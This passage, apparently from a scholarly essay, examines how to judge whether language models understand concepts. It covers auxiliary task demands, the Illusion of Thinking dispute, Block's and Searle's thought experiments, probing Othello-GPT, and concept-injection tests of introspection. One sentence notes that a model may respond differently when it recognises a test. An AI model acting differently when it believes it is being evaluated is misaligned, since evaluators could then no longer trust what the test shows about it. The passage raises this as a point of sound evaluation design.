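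In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in the test. These definitions avoid the objection, made by some people, that the distinction can't apply to a machine because a machine has no knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily suspect that a language model with a good score lacks the competence, but rarely suspect that one with a bad score has it.

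### What else the test demands

An *auxiliary demand* is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf suggest checking that the requirement makes the system do worse and that it is conceptually independent of the ability.

In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways to test whether a model is sensitive to grammar. One is to show it two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask which is better English. The other is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. Models often did better when their probabilities were compared. Saying which sentence is grammatical takes an extra skill, which many fluent speakers never need. Hu and Roger Levy had reported a similar gap in 2023, and Hu and Frank found that it was larger in smaller models. Those models are now old, and a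 current chatbot would have no trouble with the question about the children, but the experiments show that a test can hide an ability that a model has.

A test can also leave a model too little computation to use its ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat an internal processing step as often as its users choose before it answers. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With the same training and the same question, it preferred the wrong answer, "jars", after a few steps and the correct one, "glow sticks", after more. A commercial model that has to answer without reasoning first may fail for the same reason.

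Removing a demand doesn't guarantee a clear result. For example, *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested theory of mind in 17 models with 192 short stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and either sees or misses another character moving it. Instead of answering a question, the models only had to continue a sentence such as "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two locations. These are the results for three sizes (in billions of parameters) of OLMo 2, whose training data is public and did not contain the stories.

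| Size | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The largest model would score 98% on a test that used only the word "thinks" and only stories in which Ed misses the move, but 35% if Ed saw the move in every story.

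The word "thinks" may explain the 35%. We tend to say that somebody "thinks" something when they may be wrong and "knows" it when they are right, so "thinks" suggests that Ed is mistaken. Trott and colleagues found in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) that "thinks" seems to bias people in the same direction. If the word is causing the errors, removing it should improve the scores. When Ed sees the move, removing it raises the two larger models' scores from 19% to 90% and from 35% to 75%.

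But removing "thinks" also lowers their scores when Ed misses the move, so the hint also accounted for part of the 98%. Averaging over both kinds of story corrects for this, because a model that ignored what Ed saw would average 50% with either wording. With "goes to get", the largest model averages 79%, so it evidently uses the information about what Ed saw. The smallest averages 52% and nearly always picks the place where the keys really are.

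### The people in the comparison

People's results help show whether a test is unfair if the people and the models took it under the same conditions. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. Both studies used models that are now obsolete, but an examiner could still make the same mistake by explaining the layout of a payoff table to students and not to M.

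Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fair, and takes his examples from machine vision:

- *Limit the machine like a person.* Researchers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no change but a network calls it a dog. When the networks had to view the pictures through a model of the human retina, an alteration needed visibly doglike features to fool them, and it then fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
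- *Limit people like the machine.* Some networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". This looks absurd, but the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- *Adapt the task to each.* People's ability to recognise an object from a fragment of a photograph collapses suddenly when the fragment gets too small, whereas a network's had seemed to decline gradually. The researchers had chosen the fragments by testing people. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, chose fragments by testing the network, its accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

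Some comparisons rely on an idea of what people can do instead of results from actual people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word *anthropofabulation* for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. He found the habit in research on apes, where children sat on a familiar adult's lap during the test while chimpanzees faced a stranger through Plexiglas. Critics of neural networks say that a person can learn to draw an unfamiliar letter from one example. Buckner replies that people can do so only after years of practice with other letters. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, under which people's grammatical mistakes count as slips of performance but a model must be nearly perfect to be credited with competence.

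Millière and Rathkopf use the term *anthropocentric bias* for holding models to human standards without good reason. One form is assuming that every failure shows a lack of competence. Another is dismissing a success because the model reached it in a way that people usually wouldn't. If M finds Ann's strictly dominant strategy by subtracting one row of payoffs from another and checking that every result is positive, it has used a general method, even though few students would choose it.

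These warnings show that "no person would make that mistake" is a prediction about people that needs to be checked, but they don't show that models have the competence in question. The students who take M's test for comparison should get the same instructions as M, and no more time or scrap paper than the equivalent of what M's settings allow.

### Which excuses to accept

A model's defender can always find something else to blame for a failure, such as the format, the wording or the length of the answer. If any excuse is allowed, no failure will ever count against the model, and nobody can use the claim that it is competent to predict what it will do. Millière and Rathkopf's definition makes such excuses easier because it includes "ideal conditions" without specifying them. Buckner warns that people can define a competence to suit their side of an argument. He has in mind critics who say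 that a machine doesn't "really" learn and raise the standard whenever it succeeds, but a defender can just as easily lower it.

An excuse for a failure should be treated as a hypothesis. Someone who blames a particular demand of the test has to predict which change to the test will lead to success, and then make that change. For example, infants who didn't reach for hidden objects showed signs of knowing the objects were still there when researchers measured how long they looked instead. But Nim, a chimpanzee, still didn't form sentences when he was taught to sign rather than speak. The changed test must also not give away the concept, or a success won't show that the model understands it.

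In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that a language model could match people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet, and their performance fell. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly and which is not part of analogy. If this explanation is right, a model with a reliable way to count should succeed, and Webb's group reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did.

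That is good evidence for the excuse, though not conclusive. A critic can reply that the program might do more than count, and that the credit belongs to the model and its code together. One could check the excuse by giving the model a list that numbers every letter in the scrambled alphabet. If the model still failed, difficulty with counting would be a poor explanation for its failures.

Firestone also describes a study that trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned some relations, such as whether two shapes touch or one encloses the other. But they stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people. The pictures, the training and the form of the answer were much alike for all these tasks, so none of them easily explains why the networks failed at this one.

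### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about whether a failure was real began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models on four puzzles that get harder as a number, N, increases. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping coloured checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river in a small boat. The model had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

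Shojaee and colleagues compared models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that don't. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, both kinds solved none. As the puzzles got close to the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models had run into a fundamental limitation.

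Alex Lawsen replied within days with *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He later said that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but some of its points are serious. The comment argues that the models ran out of room to write their answers, that some of the river puzzles had no solution, and that a long solution doesn't make a puzzle difficult. It also argues that the test failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing". When asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

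Each of these excuses implies a prediction. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 13 need 8,191. At roughly ten tokens a move, the answer for 13 disks would exceed the models' limit of about 64,000 tokens. But the models were already failing at 10 disks, where the answer needs only about 10,000. The limit therefore can't explain where the collapse began, though the models may have tended to cut long answers short.

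Small slips explain the collapse better. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability 0.999 and never notices its mistakes. Its probability of completing the puzzle is 0.999²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.77 with 8 disks, 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36 with 10 disks, and about 0.0003 with 13 disks. The score falls almost to zero even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed. Few people could write out a thousand moves without a slip either. The models failed even when they were given the method, which also suggests that their problem was carrying it out.

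The objection about the river puzzle is correct but explains only some of the failures. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so those failures should not count against the models. But one of the reasoning models also failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31. Neither impossibility nor length explains that failure, and Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle in training.

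Critics of the reply, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are widely available online, so a model could write one from memory. As with the prisoner's dilemma, the remedy is to change a rule, for example by forbidding moves between two of the pegs, and ask for a program that solves the new puzzle.

Later experiments tested the excuses. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave a model only solvable river puzzles, and it solved some with more than 100 pairs. They also let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. The results supported the excuse about impossible river puzzles, but the excuse about length did not account for all the failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

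In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used new calls to a language model for each move and caught errors by voting among several answers. This confirms that a model can make single moves very reliably. But the prompts explained the strategy, so the result isn't evidence that the model could have found it. The success also depended on the whole system, not just the model.

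The original experiment therefore supports only the claim that those models could not reliably write out long solutions in one go. It is weak evidence about whether they understood the puzzles. It also doesn't show which puzzles a current model can solve, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Why M got it wrong

Suppose the examiner shows M the first table about Ann and Ben and asks for Ann's strictly dominant strategy. The table gives Ann 3 or 1 from Top and 5 or 2 from Bottom, so the correct answer is Bottom, but M answers Top. The examiner checks the answer key, then asks again in 20 fresh conversations. M answers Top in 18 of them, so the error isn't chance. M can't be choosing the strategy with Ann's largest payoff, because that payoff is the 5 under Bottom.

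This failure is exactly what would result if M mistook Ben's numbers for Ann's. Ben's is the second number in each cell. If those numbers were Ann's, Top would give her 2 or 4 and Bottom would give her 1 or 0, so Top would be strictly dominant. In that case, M applied the concept correctly but to the wrong numbers.

This explanation predicts three things. If the examiner asks what Ann gets when she plays Bottom and Ben plays Left, M should say 1 instead of 5. It should do well on tables that list only Ann's payoffs. And it should do well on full tables if each number carries a name, as in "Ann 5, Ben 1". The examiner writes 100 new tables, including some without a strictly dominant strategy, and gets these results:

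| Layout | M's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two numbers in each cell, without names | 55% |
| Two numbers in each cell, with names | 96% |
| Ann's payoffs only | 97% |

The labels contain nothing about dominance, so the concept must have come from M. If the labels had raised M's accuracy only to 58%, the examiner would have had to drop this explanation, however well it fitted the first mistake.

An arithmetic error can look like a failure to understand strict dominance. Suppose the baker can open on Sundays or stay shut and bake for a café. If she opens, she takes £1,240 when her rival is shut and £910 when the rival is open, and pays £385 in costs. After costs, opening earns her £855 when the rival is shut, compared with £790 from the café, but £525 when the rival is open, compared with £540 from the café. Opening therefore isn't strictly dominant. M miscalculates 910 − 385 as 545, compares that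 with 540, and says that opening is strictly dominant.

M has made the right comparisons and drawn the right conclusion from a wrong number. To confirm that arithmetic is the problem, the examiner should state the profits in new stories and see whether the mistakes disappear. Reading M's working isn't enough, because M may have made that slip in only one of its many wrong answers.

Other suspected causes need other changes:

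| Suspected cause | Change that should restore success |
|---|---|
| M has too little room to reason | Allow more tokens, or remove an instruction to answer in one word |
| M takes "dominant" in its everyday sense | State the definition in the question |
| M loses track of a long story | Keep the same payoffs and cut irrelevant details |
| The marking program rejects unusual wording | Have a person mark the same answers again |

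The examiner should make one change at a time and test it both on fresh questions and on questions that M already gets right. If a change makes M answer "no" more often, for instance, it will raise the score on tables without a strictly dominant strategy and lower it on tables with one, which would indicate a new habit rather than a recovered ability. Some questions should also look like ordinary requests, because a model may respond differently when it recognises a test.

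A successful excuse protects only some claims about M. A narrow claim about tables with two unlabelled numbers in each cell still fails, because M scored 55% on them. The broad claim is still weakened, since such tables are an ordinary way to present a game and students read them easily. But the failure is no evidence against the explanatory claim about M's success with labelled tables, because the mistakes came from misreading the unlabelled tables and not from M's grasp of dominance.

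### When failure justifies a denial

The best evidence that M lacks the concept is that it fails a question that requires the concept but succeeds on others that require everything else. Suppose the examiner labels every payoff and M reads them all back correctly. M also identifies Ann's best option 98% of the time when told that Ben plays Left, and does equally well when told that he plays Right. But when asked whether an option is strictly dominant, it keeps answering yes for options that are best in only one column. It makes this mistake even when the prompt includes the definition and M has plenty of room to reason, and it does so in stories as well as tables.

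M can read the table, compare the numbers and put its answer in the right form, so the usual other explanations for its failure are ruled out. The remaining step is to require that the option is better whatever Ben does, which is what strict dominance means. If students who know the definition get the same questions right, the examiner can reasonably say that M doesn't understand the concept. M's correct answers on other tables don't show that it does, because a strictly dominant option is also best in any one column, so M could have found it by looking at only one.

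Failures without such comparisons are much weaker evidence, even when many people have tried to help the model. Filan's entrants could not get the Greek accents right, for example, but the accents came out right in translation. Nobody can try every change, so an examiner who denies that a model understands a concept should list the changes they tried and the version of the model they tested. If someone later finds a prompt that contains no hint about dominance and makes M succeed on new questions, the examiner will have to withdraw the denial.

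## What behaviour leaves open and what looking inside adds

Suppose M correctly answers questions about new tables and stories in every ordinary wording, and no known shortcut would have produced its answers. This strongly supports the broad claim. The explanatory claim, that M succeeds because it has an internal grasp of the concept's structure, is harder to establish, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. For example, a machine that had stored the test questions with their correct answers would get the same score as M, however long the test.

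### Two imaginary machines

Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981. It holds a typed conversation with a judge for up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's replies are sensible. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but Block held that it would have no intelligence of its own. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

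Nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, sequences of just 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An examiner who wants to know what explains a real model's conversation can therefore rule out a complete list of conversations. Block accepted that the machine couldn't be built but thought this didn't matter, because he was arguing against defining intelligence as a capacity for sensible behaviour, and a definition has to cover imaginary cases too.

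The objection that the list would be too big is weaker when the test is narrow. For two-by-two tables with whole-number payoffs from 1 to 100, a machine built to pass the test could store the answers (Top, Bottom or neither) for all 100 million possible sets of Ann's payoffs in about 25 megabytes. With three options each for Ann and Ben, the same list would take about 250 million gigabytes. Random payoffs in larger tables therefore rule out a complete list, but not a shortcut, which needs almost no storage.

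John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, argues that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The rules tell him which characters to send back, based only on their shapes, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that he still doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it would have nothing that he lacks.

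According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the first system's answers about what it understands are no evidence about the second. Both sides agree on what answers the room gives, so those answers can't settle the dispute.

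Looking inside a model could settle whether it is intelligent if Block is right, but not if Searle is, because an inspector would find only more rules for handling symbols. Suppose the rulebook in Searle's room tells him to compare Ann's payoffs one column at a time. The explanatory claim about strict dominance would then be true of the room, because its answers would come from a procedure with the same structure as the concept. Searle could accept that and still deny that anything in the room understands.

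### The statistical explanation

No finite set of answers proves how somebody reached them, but we routinely infer other people's reasoning by looking for the best explanation of what they say and do. If M gives correct answers for 500 large tables with random payoffs, a general method of comparing payoffs is a much better explanation than memory. How strong that inference is depends on what other explanations are available.

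Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, offers an explanation that would cover everything a language model writes. She starts with older programs such as Word2Vec, which represent each word by a list of numbers and give similar lists to words that appear in similar places. "Man" and "policeman" can both come before "found the suspect", so their lists will be alike. The program needs no information about what a policeman is. Its output looks meaningful because the people who wrote the text put words where their meanings required.

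Titus argues that a system understands meanings only if those meanings help to causally explain why it works as it does. She calls this the Functioning Criterion. According to her Statistical Hypothesis, language models don't meet it. They reproduce patterns in where words appear, and those patterns reflect meaning only because people used the words meaningfully. She applies the hypothesis to GPT-3 and ChatGPT as well as Word2Vec, because they were all trained to make the same sort of prediction.

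The usual objection to Titus's argument is that it commits what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy", because a training objective doesn't determine how a system meets it. If a payoff table and a question come before a correct answer in the training text, a network that compares the payoffs will predict that answer better than one that relies only on which words tend to go together. Titus considers this the most interesting reply to her argument. She agrees that researchers could support it by analysing what causes what inside a network, but found the evidence available in 2023 weak. The dispute is therefore partly about what is inside these networks, which researchers can investigate.

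### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip many discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the state of the board.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves reliably, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had withheld from its training. Those games make up about a quarter of all possible games. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat the experiments on this model as some of the best evidence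 that a language model can keep track of a changing situation.

As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from those activations, such as whether a square is empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the probe has learned. A positive score means yes. Li's linear probes did badly at identifying black and white discs, but more complicated probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were almost perfect if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

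A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. M's prompt contains all of Ann's payoffs, so a complicated probe could recover them from M's activations and work out the strictly dominant strategy itself, even if M had not. A linear probe can do much less calculation, which is why Nanda's result was important. A probe can also learn the wrong thing. If researchers train it only on tables that have a strictly dominant strategy, it may learn to detect the option with the largest payoff.

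Both teams tested whether Othello-GPT used its record of the board by changing the activations. For example, they made the record show a black disc as white, without changing the list of moves. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because changing a record that the model did not use would not have affected its moves.

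Researchers could do something similar with M and the original table, in which Bottom gives Ann a higher payoff than Top in both columns. Suppose one part of M's activations records that Bottom is better if Ben plays Left, and another part records that Bottom is better if Ben plays Right. Reversing only one record should make M answer that Ann has no strictly dominant strategy, and reversing both should make it choose Top. If M answered with nonsense instead, the researchers might only have damaged it.

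### Good directions from an impossible map

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave legal turns and valid routes between places, and the researchers could usually use probes to identify which junction a route had reached. These results alone might suggest that the models had learned the street map.

The researchers then checked whether the models' directions were consistent with a possible map. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same next turns, but the models often treated them differently. When the researchers reconstructed the map that the directions implied, it contained streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. Closing 1% of the streets, which forced detours, cut the models' accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

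Vafa and colleagues applied the same kind of test to two models that played Othello. Both nearly always made legal moves, but the one trained on random legal moves did well on the test and the one trained on championship games did not. So a model can contain accurate information about the current position without coherently representing how positions are related.

Vafa and colleagues discovered the impossible map from the models' outputs, without changing anything inside them. Tests on ordinary routes hadn't checked for it. The equivalent test for M would give it the same game in two forms, such as a table and a story, and then make the same change to both. If M understands how the payoffs are related, its answers to both should change in the same way.

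### Markers of the impossible

Looking inside can also show that a model has more information than its outputs suggest. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues tested whether models give higher probabilities to unlikely events than to impossible ones. Under certain conditions every model did worse than chance, for instance by giving a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to a sentence describing an unlikely but possible event. But the probability of a sentence also depends partly on how common its words are and how closely they are related.

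Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction in the activations instead. They used sentences in four categories. For example, a person might chill a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, subtracted the activations for one from those for the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction in the network's activations. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

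They then tried these directions on different kinds of sentence. Some described biological impossibilities, such as being born with wings, whereas the original examples broke laws of physics. In others, the probable and inconceivable sentences contained the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions distinguished the categories as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes far better. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports roughly 85% accuracy even for similar categories such as improbable and impossible, where guessing would score 50%.

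The directions also reflected human uncertainty. The table shows how many people judged each of three events possible, and what Lepori and colleagues predicted from the activations and from the sentence probabilities of one model, Gemma-2-9B.

| Someone is about to stay awake for | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
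| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

These results come mostly from decoding. Lepori and colleagues also report that changing activations along the directions influenced what the models wrote, but they call that evidence preliminary. The results were much less clear in models with fewer than two billion parameters, and the largest model had only 13 billion. It is also uncertain what the direction that separates improbable from impossible sentences represents. It was related to how likely people found an event, but also to how easy the event was to imagine and how grammatical the sentence was. The models therefore have information that helps to separate the categories, but this does not show that they understand what makes an event impossible.

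### Three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to consist in seeing connections, and distinguish three tiers according to what a model connects.

| Tier | What the model does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Connects different descriptions of the same thing | A "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Connects concepts into facts, and keeps track of changes | Recall of facts, and Othello-GPT's record of the board |
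| Principled | Replaces many separate facts with one rule | A network that learned modular addition |

For the conceptual tier, researchers at Anthropic used a *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature affected the output, but the setting was too extreme to show how Claude normally uses the feature. Researchers also dispute how often sparse autoencoders find features that a model really has, because these autoencoders can find apparent features even in networks with random weights.

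At the second tier, researchers have used interventions to find the layers that add facts about a subject when its name appears in the text. When the bridge is named, for example, these layers add the fact that it is in San Francisco. Othello-GPT goes further because it updates its record as the game changes. But Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden information, so this success is weak evidence that a model can keep track of the wider world.

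The evidence for the third tier is the most detailed. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 55 + 71 is 13 rather than 126. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on some of these sums and tested it on the others. At first it got all the training sums right but did badly on new ones, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

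The researchers found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle. For a number a, the angle is 2πka/113, where k sets how quickly the angle goes round the circle. The network combined the angles α and β of the two numbers using standard formulas such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It then in effect gave every possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer scores 1, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. But if k is 1, the answers on either side score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998. Larger values of k separate neighbouring answers better but give high scores to some distant ones. The network therefore combined the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scored high on all of them.

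The researchers switched off either this method or the rest of the network at different points in training, and showed that the method had formed before the accuracy on new sums jumped. The network had begun like LOOK-UP and ended like EQUATION. Nobody could have told from a record of its right answers that it was using angles. But the network was tiny and had only one task, and its training penalised large weights, which favoured replacing memorised answers with something more compact.

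### Good methods alongside crude ones

Large language models can combine several mechanisms to do one task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism to estimate the total at about 92 and others to work out the last digit, then combines the results to get 95. Othello-GPT also uses special-purpose rules alongside its record of the board, including some that depend on how far the game has progressed. It seems to rely less on this record near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by then.

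Beckmann and Queloz call the mechanisms inside a model a "motley mix". A model may have a good mechanism that doesn't determine its answer. For example, researchers have found a circuit (a group of components that work together) that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content can override it. The model is then more likely to reject a valid argument because it contains an absurd premise, such as "all vegetation is an institution".

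M could likewise contain both a circuit that compares payoffs column by column and a cruder mechanism that looks for the largest payoff. Suppose researchers find both and switch them off in turn, with these results:

| Switched off | Accuracy when there is a strictly dominant strategy | Accuracy when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 90% |
| Column-by-column circuit | 96% | 5% |
| Largest-payoff mechanism | 97% | 97% |

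When a table has a strictly dominant strategy, M can find it with either the column-by-column circuit or the largest-payoff mechanism, so the circuit is not needed to explain those correct answers. When there is no such strategy, M hardly ever answers correctly without the circuit, so the explanatory claim is well supported for those answers. Switching off the largest-payoff mechanism nearly eliminates M's mistakes on these tables, which shows that the mechanism causes most of them.

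Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model is relying on a unifying principle or many shallow rules. That seems slightly too strong. With well-chosen questions, an examiner can rule out any particular rule they have thought of, but not a combination of rules that nobody has thought of. A large network can contain a great many such combinations.

### Noticing a thought and naming it

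M's account of which mechanism it used may be convincing yet have nothing to do with what happened inside it, because models learn from human text full of such accounts. Testing the account requires independent knowledge of the model's internal state. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, obtained this knowledge by creating the state himself.

He first recorded a model's activations for a text that involved some concept, such as writing in capital letters, and subtracted those for a similar text that didn't. He then added the difference to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, a method called *concept injection*. He told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20%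 of the time. Without an injection, the models in regular use made no false claims of detection in 100 trials.

Injecting a concept makes the model more likely to mention that concept. If researchers inject "bread", the model may guess "bread" without having recognised anything about its own state. Saying "yes" is harder to explain that way, because bread has no particular connection with the word "yes". So although the model appears to have a single ability, unreliable but real, to know what it is thinking about, naming the concept is weaker evidence of this than saying "yes".

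Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They scored detecting an injection separately from naming its concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections but correctly named the concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly recognised the injected concepts, we would expect more of their wrong guesses to be related to those concepts.

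Three further experiments separated the two abilities:

- *A hint.* The researchers made it look as if the model had already said the injected word earlier in the conversation. This helped with naming more than with detection at every layer.
- *Stopping the injection early.* When they stopped injecting before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in one of the later layers.
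- *Timing.* Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Right ones often came later, after as many as 43 words on average, as if the injected concept needed time to displace "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably identify what it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this with evidence from inside another model, Gemma 3 27B, where detection and identification rely on largely different mechanisms in different layers.

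Even detection needs careful controls, because an injection may simply make a model more inclined to agree. In one setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was also as likely to answer yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked whether it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald still think detection is real, because at some layers Qwen answered yes to the original question clearly more often than to any of the control questions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports a further criticism, that a general mechanism for detecting unusual activity could explain the results, but argues that noticing a change in one's own internal state may still count as introspection.

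If M says, "I compared Ann's payoffs in each column", its explanation may justify the answer about Ann but be wrong about how M got it. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use for calculations. The statement is evidence that M can explain strict dominance, but researchers would have to look at M's activations to find out whether M made that comparison.

### What an observer can justify from outside

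We can test the narrow claim most directly by asking M a fair sample of the questions the claim covers, so we don't need internal evidence. We don't strictly need it for the broad claim either, but looking inside M can change how much we trust M on untried cases. If researchers found that M used a general method for comparing payoffs, we would have more reason to expect success with payoffs of 412.5 than if they found a rule that worked only for whole numbers below ten.

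Only the explanatory claim needs internal evidence, because it is about what produces the answers. Ideally, researchers would find where M records its comparisons, change those records, and see its answers change as expected. They would have to do this for each success they want to explain, since M may use different mechanisms for tables and for stories.

Behaviour can refute the explanatory claim without anyone looking inside M. It would do so if M kept choosing the largest payoff on tables without a strictly dominant strategy. Behaviour can also support the claim by ruling out other explanations. An outside observer might have good reason to conclude that M's answers can't all have come from memory of published questions, or from choosing the largest payoff, the highest total or the best worst case. The observer could then reasonably call comparing columns the best explanation anyone had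 proposed, as long as they added that nobody had checked it inside M.

For many commercial models, only the company and the people it gives access to can make that check. Outside researchers can examine models with published weights, as Lederman and Mahowald did, and learn which mechanisms are possible. But finding a column-by-column circuit in Llama would not show that M has one, even if both models gave the same answers to every question.

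## How much evidence is enough

The examiner can't ask M every question about strict dominance, so they have to stop at some point and make a claim that other people may rely on. When they can reasonably stop depends partly on statistics and partly on what would happen if the claim were wrong.

### A passing grade and no ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding by how well a person or machine answers questions. Their definition has five parts:

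- The *scope* is a set of questions, together with how likely each one is to come up. "Arithmetic" would be too vague, because we expect more of a prize-winning mathematician than of a fifteen-year-old. Natural rewordings of a question also belong to the scope.
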